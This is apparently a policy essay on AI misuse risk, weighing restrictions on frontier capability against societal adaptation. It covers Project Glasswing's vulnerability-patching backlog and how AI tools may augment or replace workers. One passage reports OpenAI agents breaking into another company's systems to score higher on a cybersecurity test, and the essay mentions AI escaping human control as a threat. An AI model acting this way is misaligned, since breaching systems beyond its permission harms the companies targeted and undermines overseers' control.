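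Each method can restrict a fixed capability only for a limited time. Tracking AI chips works while an attack needs a large cluster. Protecting weights from theft doesn't stop a company from releasing them, and safeguards stop working when a developer loses control of the model. To make the restriction permanent, governments would also have to stop publication and then supervise smaller and smaller computers.

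Toner accepts most of the premises: attackers exist, current defences can't reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people. But Toner rejects the conclusion that access must be restricted indefinitely, because a serious attempt would fail and would damage freedom. Toner proposes instead to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

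Suppose tests in January show that a dangerous capability is six months away, and an open-weight model with that capability follows the first closed one four months later. The buffer between the warning and the open-weight release is then ten months. A restriction can lengthen it by delaying that release, which is why Toner supports keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasting can lengthen it by giving an earlier warning, for example through *uplift* trials, which measure how much more successful people are at a task when they have AI help. An extra month of warning adds as much to the buffer as an extra month of restriction, and it takes nothing away from legitimate users.

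These buffers run out. Toner judged that the buffer for AI that can help novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's tests of Deep Research, a research tool it launched in February 2025. Deep Research ran on a version of the model o3, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above o3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. By that measure of general ability, the buffer lasted about eleven months. Virology could be different, but we can't assume that this buffer hasn't run out.

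Toner says that buffers may be too short. If someone found a technique that suddenly made publicly available models much better at hacking, there would be no buffer. Defences could also be very hard to build, and if several threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Some people hope that defenders can always use a newer model than attackers have. Toner thinks this works in some cases but also takes preparation, since a hospital doesn't become safer just because a better model exists.

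Much of the disagreement with nonproliferation is about duration. When Toner presses its supporters, many say they want a delay of a year or two, which is compatible with the buffer strategy. But Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting an indefinite barrier. To maintain one, governments would need either an agreement covering every country able to build such models or a lasting physical bottleneck, and they currently have neither.

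Toner exempts restrictions aimed at frontier models from the argument. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from running eight of them in a basement, but they may well limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for the most advanced models. Toner also exempts the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Societies have often adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people. That is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't make restriction last any longer. If some fixed level of capability is enough for a system to escape control, the cost of reaching that level will fall too, which is the problem that *The Closing Window* describes. Limits on the frontier can delay the first such system, but the delay is useful only if researchers learn to control it before others can build one cheaply.

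### What a restriction costs in liberty

Longer-lasting restrictions generally have to reach more people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", offer a way to judge when a government has gone too far, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it has three marks:

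- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that someone expects instead of harm that has happened. This is harder to justify when a less restrictive option, such as improving resilience, would also work.
- It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse, or the public that loses access to the tool.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

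An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the better the justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every intervention that has some of them. They regard chip export controls as modest, since countries routinely restrict sensitive exports, and they think voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare. They mainly object to a regime that would license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access even to models that companies keep on their own servers.

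The history of encryption in the United States supports caution about permanent restrictions. When encryption software spread, the federal government restricted its export, proposed back doors so that officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The fear was reasonable, since criminals do use encryption. But courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A permanent restriction would have blocked uses that hardly anyone could have valued in advance, and a calculation based on present uses would have missed them.

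The other precedent followed the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The first draft of a bill introduced by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions. Congress removed most of the second mark, because the law now fell on people who shared responsibility for the harm. A law on AI could similarly punish a person who strips a model's safeguards for a customer they know to be planning an attack, while leaving other publishers alone. Such a law would deter fewer people than a ban and do little about careless publishers.

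The historical evidence is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite led Americans to accept more FBI surveillance. Neither encryption nor a bomb recipe could plausibly start a pandemic, so that society coped with both is only weak evidence that it could cope with biological weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan report an opposing view from the journalist Derek Thompson. He agrees with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but thinks its risks differ from those of earlier technologies because new capabilities emerge that even developers did not expect. If AI is abnormal in this way, he reasons, the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He doesn't specify the restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan infer support for them from the conclusion that AI is abnormal.

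Unexpected capabilities weaken the case for relying on buffers, because nobody can prepare for a danger that nobody has forecast. They also weaken the case for targeted restrictions, since a filter for virology won't catch a hazard in a field that no one thought to test. They are a stronger argument for testing before release and for the power to withhold a particular model when the tests find a hazard. A government could have both under an ordinary statute with a right of appeal, which would avoid the third mark and limit the second.

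Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. The request is fair when costs are falling, because a rule that covers ten companies today may have to cover thousands of small firms in five years to have the same effect. A legislature can address this by giving the restriction an end date or tying it to a test of whether open-weight models have caught up.

They acknowledge a practical weakness in their own remedy. Resilience needs funding from legislatures and work by many agencies, companies and local governments, and the United States has been slow at all of this. A restriction may need only a single decision by one executive. If the realistic alternative is inaction, an imperfect restriction looks better than it does when compared with a well-funded resilience programme.

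### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan say that the gap between frontier and public capabilities is "at most a few months", and conclude that resilience should come first. The measurements suggest that the gap is closer to half a year for cyberattacks. Resilience should still come first, but the restriction may still be worth having.

In the invented biology example, the filter prevented $40 million of harm a year and cost $200,000 a year in lost uses. If an open-weight model made the filter useless after three months, the filter would have prevented $10 million of harm and cost $50,000, so the benefit would still be 200 times the cost. Benefits and losses that build up month by month shrink together, so a short life alone never makes the losses exceed the benefits.

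One-off costs change the result, because the protection must last long enough to outweigh them. Suppose that instead of using a filter, a government creates a licensing agency that provides the same protection but costs $30 million to set up. The public is almost $10 million better off if the protection lasts a year, but about $20 million worse off if it lasts three months. Even brief protection often brings a lasting loss of liberty, because surveillance powers and licensing rules tend to outlive the problem that justified them. When the lag is short, the best restrictions are therefore those that are as easy to remove as to introduce, such as filters, staged releases and vetted access.

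The value of a delay also depends on the type of attacker. If attackers act on impulse or give up easily, withholding the capability for three months prevents most of the attacks they would have made in that time. Delaying a patient group, which is probably the more realistic kind for biological weapons, helps almost only if others use the time to build a defence, because the group will wait and attack three months later.

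Some heads of AI companies now argue for delay on these grounds. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies may have to pace development so that society has time to strengthen its defenses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes the remark and reports that OpenAI had paused its model training. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

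### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced an actual delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

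Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, Eli Lifland published an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

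The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic postponed one stage of its work by six weeks, which delays the resulting capabilities by an estimated two to three days. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods and running smaller experiments in the meantime, so the model they start in January should benefit from what they learn. On the median estimate, this research makes up for about 39 or 40 of the 42 days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the period on later stages of training anyway. If so, the real delay might be shorter than six weeks.

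A different kind of delay has a much larger effect in the same model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new model, and each model arrives later partly because the previous one started helping later. The comparison with the pretraining delay is imperfect, because that delay happened once and this calculation assumes that companies keep to the waiting period throughout. Still, it suggests that what a delay interrupts matters more than its nominal length. Even the 126 days from a 60-day wait would fall well short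 of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

These are all model outputs with wide uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project isn't neutral about them. Lifland wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. They disagree about how much time is necessary, but on either estimate of the lead, one country acting alone can't gain several years.

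The median of two to three days is the relevant figure for a health ministry or power company that wants to know how much extra time it has to prepare, but Anthropic's security staff can use all six weeks to protect the weights before the new model exists. If that work prevents a theft, it preserves every restriction that depends on the company keeping control of the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This keeps a finished model from attackers until the pause ends or an open-weight model catches up.

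## Planning adaptation when a capability will spread

The months gained by a restriction are useful only if someone uses them to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues group the possible preparations by the stage at which they act, and describe a cycle that a society must repeat as AI changes. Cyberattacks are a good test case because in 2026 Anthropic gave defenders early access to a dangerous capability and then published figures on the results.

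### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Avoidance* reduces harmful use by making it harder or less attractive. For example, a government can keep attackers from getting something they need, or make punishment credible. Bernardi and colleagues count penalties as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the harm, because the threat of punishment deters people beforehand. *Defence* reduces the initial harm if the harmful use still happens, and *remedy* reduces the damage that follows from that harm.

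One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance could mean international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers, although such groups may fear retaliation less than a state would. Defence could mean using AI to find and patch security flaws, or having organisations share information about attacks. Remedy includes backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, and compensation schemes that spread the cost.

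Each kind of measure reduces a different term in a simple product:

Expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on a region's hospitals, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI lets the criminals make four times as many attempts, it rises to $400 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would then reduce it to $50 million, less than before AI. These numbers are invented, and in practice the three factors affect one another. For example, better defences at one hospital may lead criminals to make more attempts on poorly defended ones.

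### The adaptation cycle and its conditions

The cycle has three steps. A society identifies and assesses a risk, then identifies and assesses possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. The first step starts from a *threat model*, a description of the particular path from an AI system to the damage. Evidence for it can come from pre-release tests, usage records and incidents. In the second step, society may have to invent a response, as car makers did with airbags, and it has to consider what each response costs and whether it interferes with good uses. The measurements from the third step show whether to expand, change or drop each response.

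Road safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts how road deaths rose with the number of vehicles but began to fall around 1970, even as that number kept growing. Seatbelts and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, and speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving also helped. But this took most of a century, and Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. Open-weight models catch up in months, so reacting to AI this slowly would usually be too late.

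Adaptation is therefore a realistic plan only under certain conditions:

- The threat is known well enough that people can say what they are preparing for.
- Defenders control at least one step between the capability and the damage.
- They have enough time to change that step before the capability is widely available.
- Someone has both the money and the duty to make the change.

The last condition is easy to overlook, because a measure can be cheap and effective and still be nobody's job.

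### How defenders came to benefit from earlier tools

Software security has already been through one transition of this kind. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe automated tools that have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, test a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but they became mainly defensive without governments having to restrict them. Most of the organisations that paid for their development were defenders, who also had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

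When malicious programs first spread across the internet by themselves, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan think government investment in security could plausibly have reduced the harm in those years.

The precedent meets the condition about control very well, because whoever maintains a program can repair it for all its users. It is weaker on time. Anthropic says in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for defenders, that its strongest models greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Any delay in fixing a known flaw is therefore more dangerous than it used to be.

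### Project Glasswing and privileged access

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release. The project was meant to let organisations that maintain important software find and fix its flaws before attackers had a model as good. Founding members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The project began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic announced it would add about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

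Glasswing combines two of the three responses. Keeping the model from the public was a restriction, and the partners used the extra time to adapt. The later split between Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos for vetted organisations makes this arrangement more permanent. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company was adding Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, and creating a $35 million fund for open-source security.

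By 22 May, partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in a single version of the Firefox browser. Organisations that own their code can also repair it quickly. Claude Security's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a weaker, publicly available model.

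Given that last figure, it is unclear how much of a head start the partners had. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have done much of the same work with public models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks, which is some evidence against him. But those simulations test much more than finding flaws, so they don't settle whether Mythos is better at it.

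### How many flaws get fixed

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that this is the only part of the work outsiders can measure. The figures don't include flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) recorded Anthropic's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

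| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so those may include false alarms.

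Candidate flaws also have to wait for review before they join this queue. Claude models had flagged 37,966 by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, or 17%. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real, including flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. That rate may not hold for the other 83%.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of repairs much lower, at 217 in total and only 15 between 8 September and 2 November, when Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. KIberblick attributes the gap to different definitions. VulnCheck counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. At the average pace since May, maintainers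 would have patched about 180 flaws in those eight weeks, so the figure of 15 probably reflects slow record-keeping more than a halt in repairs. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on vulnerabilities. By either count, the great majority of reported flaws remain open.

The 5,087 reports average only about seven and a half per project, but Anthropic is not the only sender, and every report takes work to judge. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes this work from the perspective of someone who packages open-source software for others. A maintainer has to decide how serious a report is and whether the fix that came with it is sound or breaks something else. An effort to fix one weakness can create another when a maintainer can't keep up, because people whose software depends on that project then have to take on more work.

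According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. KIberblick says curl now accepts reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many. That saves the maintainers work, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

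### Whether the fixes arrive in time

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, whoever found the flaw then waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch, for a total of about 59 days. Barry estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed ones on cybersecurity, so defenders have about four months to spare for a single flaw that someone reports promptly.

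The trouble comes from the queue. Suppose a small project can repair only one serious flaw at a time, and each takes two weeks. In six months it will repair 13, nine of them early enough to leave users the full 45 days. If it received 40 reports at the start, 27 flaws will still be open when a comparable open-weight model appears. A better scanner would make no difference to that number, but a second maintainer working at the same pace would reduce it to 14. (The two-week average also covers only the flaws that maintainers have actually patched, which may have been the easier ones.)

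Even the 45 days offer less protection than they once did. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can work out an attack from public clues about a flaw, so keeping the details secret no longer delays attackers as long. Epoch AI's tests on Firefox suggest that a public repair can be one of those clues. Faster repair therefore has to come with faster release and installation, and Anthropic's count of patches does not measure how many users have installed them.

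Events in 2026 roughly fit this picture. Nathan Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview. Its developer published the weights less than six months after Glasswing began. In November, some weeks after that release, maintainers had still patched only an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

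No disaster had followed by then. More than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. By 30 October he was more nervous. A rush of critical flaws had become public in what people called "Black October", and hackers had just robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He still expected an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about those 442, but it is little evidence about the thousands that nobody has fixed or published.

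The models have also improved. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no planted weakness. With their safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone could have a model this capable by mid-2027. Defenders would then have a new deadline to meet while still working through much of the old backlog.

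Anthropic has begun to act on its own figures. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. This is how the third step of the cycle should feed back into the second. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects is less clearly a step in that direction. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the service as a response to a shortage of people to check findings. Projects that join get reports faster because nobody at Anthropic or its partner firms reviews the reports first, so the checking falls to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up.

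### Measuring resilience

Glasswing looks much less successful when judged by the number of flaws patched than by the number found. The most useful measure would be the time from the report of a flaw until most users have installed the repair, because that can be compared with the open-weight lag. An equivalent measure for remedy would be the number of days a hospital can treat patients safely without its network, which a drill can establish before any attack.

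A government also needs to compare whole countries or sectors. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes to do this with indicators of a society's vulnerability to AI-related risks, its "resilience capital" and its potential for transformation. It adapts existing methods for studying resilience to other risks. For cyberattacks, the indicators might include the share of hospitals that run software with known flaws, the number of trained responders, and how easily a public service could switch to a different system.

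The framework is meant to complement tests of the models. Two countries can face the same model with very different defences, so the framework would let a developer or regulator set risk thresholds and plan a release according to how ready a society is. This works when the developer can offer the model in some countries and withhold it from others. Once the weights are public, every country gets the model at once, however prepared it is, and the indicators can only help to decide where to send assistance. Any such index could also mislead if it counts plans and budgets more than results, since a hospital may have a written recovery plan that nobody has tried.

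### Why governments underinvest

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute slow progress on resilience in the United States to decades of growing procedure and accumulating veto points, where one objection can stop a policy. When they wrote, even measures with support on both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency rules and audits, had not led to concrete federal action. On cybersecurity, they could point to a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination.

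They also think restrictions are more morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Spending on hospital computers punishes nobody, and politicians struggle to take credit for it because, when it works best, voters never hear about the attack.

Bernardi and colleagues identify further obstacles that a larger budget would only partly remove. People in government, industry and research need a shared understanding of which measures work. Organisations need the technical skill to carry them out, and some measures fail unless several countries cooperate. Companies also have a reason to wait for somebody else to act, because a company that repairs a widely used program protects thousands of others that pay nothing. This is a standard argument for public funding, and it applies especially to open-source software.

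### When "adapt" means leaving victims to cope

Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. A critic could object that the costs then fall on hospitals, volunteers and taxpayers, who did not choose to release the product. The critic could add that saying "society will adapt" can amount to telling victims to look after themselves.

The objection is right about what happens by default, and the figures for open-source software support it. Anthropic pays security firms to review some findings and offers its scanner for free, but maintainers do most of the repair work, unpaid. Its $35 million fund, split equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, would give each about $51,000. That could pay for some months of an engineer's time, which would help but is hardly enough for a project that faces a new wave of reports with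 every model.

Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and call efforts like Glasswing important but insufficient. Many organisations don't write software, so they gain from Glasswing only if their suppliers fix a flaw and their own staff then install the update. A small firm without IT staff may never install it. Such firms have good reason to worry, because the first network that Mythos Preview broke into in the AI Security Institute's tests imitated that of a small, weakly defended company. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, a model with that ability is now free to download.

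These organisations would benefit most from protection that doesn't depend on installing every patch in time. Anthropic's advice to defenders includes safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and logs that help staff notice an intrusion. None of this is new, and most of it is cheap for a large company, but a small school may need somebody else to set it up. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals and small businesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

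A legislature that decides against a restriction can answer the objection by deciding at the same time who pays. It could charge developers, because they create the risk, or use general taxation, because the public shares the benefits. A levy is harder to collect from a foreign company that publishes model weights for free, so some public money will probably be necessary. Compensation and insurance can spread the remaining losses, but insurance helps only those who could afford it beforehand. In each case, the plan should name the organisation responsible, its budget and a date based on when the capability is expected to spread. Without these, the fourth condition for adaptation is not met, and the case for keeping the restriction becomes stronger.

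Some harms can't be undone. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, or bring back a patient who died because a hospital lost its systems. Bernardi and colleagues also warn of damage that becomes permanent if it goes unchecked even for a short time. Plans for such harms have to rely on avoidance, defence and the few remedies that act before the damage is complete, such as a generator that starts when the power fails. If these measures can't be ready in time, a temporary restriction may be the only protection for the people at risk.

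## Telling augmentation from replacement in the design of a system

When the harm is lost work, a developer or employer can redesign the AI system instead of leaving everyone else to adapt to it. But it is often hard to tell in advance whether a design will support workers or replace them. Economists' tests for this start from what a job consists of.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation gives some of those tasks to machines, while new technologies can add tasks that nobody did before. The number of people an employer needs depends on how much work there is and how much human time it still takes:

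Workers needed = amount of work × human hours per unit of work ÷ hours per worker

Suppose ten clerks each spend 40 hours a week on customer complaints, half on routine replies and half on disputes. If AI takes over the routine replies, 200 of the 400 hours disappear and the company needs five clerks. If the cheaper service then attracts 50% more customers, the disputes take 300 hours, enough work for seven or eight clerks. If the company also asks them to trace the faults behind the complaints, a new task that takes 100 hours, it needs all ten again. This invented example shows why the share of a job that AI can do doesn't determine how many people will lose their jobs.

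Acemoglu and colleagues argue that expertise is well paid only if valuable work requires it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Controllers train for years, while crossing guards can learn the job in three days at most.

A technology can create jobs and still lower pay. Ride-hailing apps let people drive for a living without knowing the streets. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60%, while their earnings fell relative to the average.

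### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories. Four of the examples below come from electrical work and the last from medicine.

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Workers' share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
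| Capital-augmenting: improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation: does the task in the worker's place | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating: generates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet, fibre optics, and lighting that responds to who is in the room | Up | Up | Yes, unambiguously |
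| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do what only experts could | A pulse oximeter, with which a medical technician can read blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

All five raise output per hour, so a tool that raises productivity isn't necessarily good for workers. Suppose a better cable stripper lets electricians install 50% more cable in an hour, but competition cuts the price per metre by 40%. An hour's work then brings in 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what it did before. Customers gain from the lower price, but the electricians may earn less per hour.

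Automation does not always hurt the people who use it. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated typing and correction, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Studios pay screenwriters to craft stories, and AI, unlike word processors, threatened to lower the price of that skill.

New tasks are the exception because they create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. People had to learn to plan and maintain fibre-optic networks, and no existing expert lost income when they did. The effect is large over time. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940.

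The verdict "pro-worker" needs two qualifications. New tasks may not go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. New jobs may also require little new expertise, as did most of the 1.5 million that Amazon created between 2000 and 2024. Most technologies combine several categories, so "pro-worker" describes individual effects better than whole products.

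### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The occupation employed 161,000 people in the United States in 2024, at a median wage of $79,000. Mechanics need vocational training and federal certification, or must work under someone who is certified.

The first tool, the *Aviation Maintenance Automator*, collects data from cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a technician's hard hat and gives step-by-step instructions. Anyone who can handle basic tools and follow directions can use it. It needs a person only as eyes and hands, until robots are dexterous enough to take over. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for training that the job no longer required, so technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

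A trained mechanic using the second tool, the *AMT Assistant*, uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes. The software prompts the mechanic for more information, recommends tests and procedures, and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. The tool can help mechanics diagnose rarer faults and become experts sooner. But it also lets novices do some work that airlines used to reserve for veterans, which makes it partly expertise-levelling.

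*AMT Liftoff* helps aircraft mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it unequivocally pro-worker because it prepares people for a growing field with almost no established workers to undercut. They admit that such cases are rare and that today's trainees, once established, may resent the next version for training their competitors.

### What to ask about a design

The three tools would all appear in a brochure as help for technicians. Four questions separate them.

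| Question | Automator | Assistant | Liftoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to do? | The technician follows instructions | The technician weighs recommendations | The technician weighs recommendations |
| What skill does the work still need? | Basic use of tools | Training and experience | Aircraft skills plus new ones |
| Does the user learn? | Hardly | Yes, on the job and from practice cases | Yes, a new specialty |
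| What is the buyer's aim? | Cheaper labour, and eventually none | Better repairs from each mechanic | More mechanics for a growing field |

To find out who decides, a reviewer has to look at how people use the tool, because an "override" button is weak evidence that they make the decisions. Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant drafts maintenance reports from sensor data, and engineers can change its recommendations before a client sees them. Engineers reportedly finish their reports in half the time. A reviewer should find out how often they change a draft and how often those changes are right. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI, lists appropriate reliance on AI and the user's sense of control among the measures that developers should report.

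*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm in which junior workers handle routine problems and pass hard ones to experts. In the model, when AI automates the juniors' tasks, the firm hires fewer juniors but wants them to know more, because someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. The firm can hire people who know less if AI augments the juniors instead. The Automator lowers the skill requirement without contradicting this result, because its untrained users don't check its instructions. A reviewer should therefore ask who will notice an error, and whether a beginner could still get that job.

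An employer can find out whether users learn by testing them without the tool before and after some months of using it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such a test for programmers, on problems they haven't seen before. Field evidence on lost skills is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. In procedures without it, the rate at which they detected adenomas, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Earlier tools give some reason for optimism, since pupils who used calculators generally got better at mathematics.

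The buyer's aim matters because the same software can be used for opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, which guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, with Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same but the intention differs, and they say they can't predict whether employers will come to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

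A practical way to establish a system's aim is to ask what will happen to the time it saves. The US patent office uses an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions in seconds instead of hours. The tool makes examiners' judgement more valuable if they spend the extra time on deeper comparisons, but it only saves labour if the office just expects each examiner to handle more applications. A buyer can write the intended use of the time into a staffing plan, and a union or regulator can check a year later whether the plan was followed.

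### The Turing Trap and the reasons for underinvestment

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson explains why the choice between augmenting and replacing workers affects more than a tool's users. Many researchers have aimed at human-like AI since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that as machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. If people remain necessary for the machines to be productive, he argues, they can insist on a share of what is produced.

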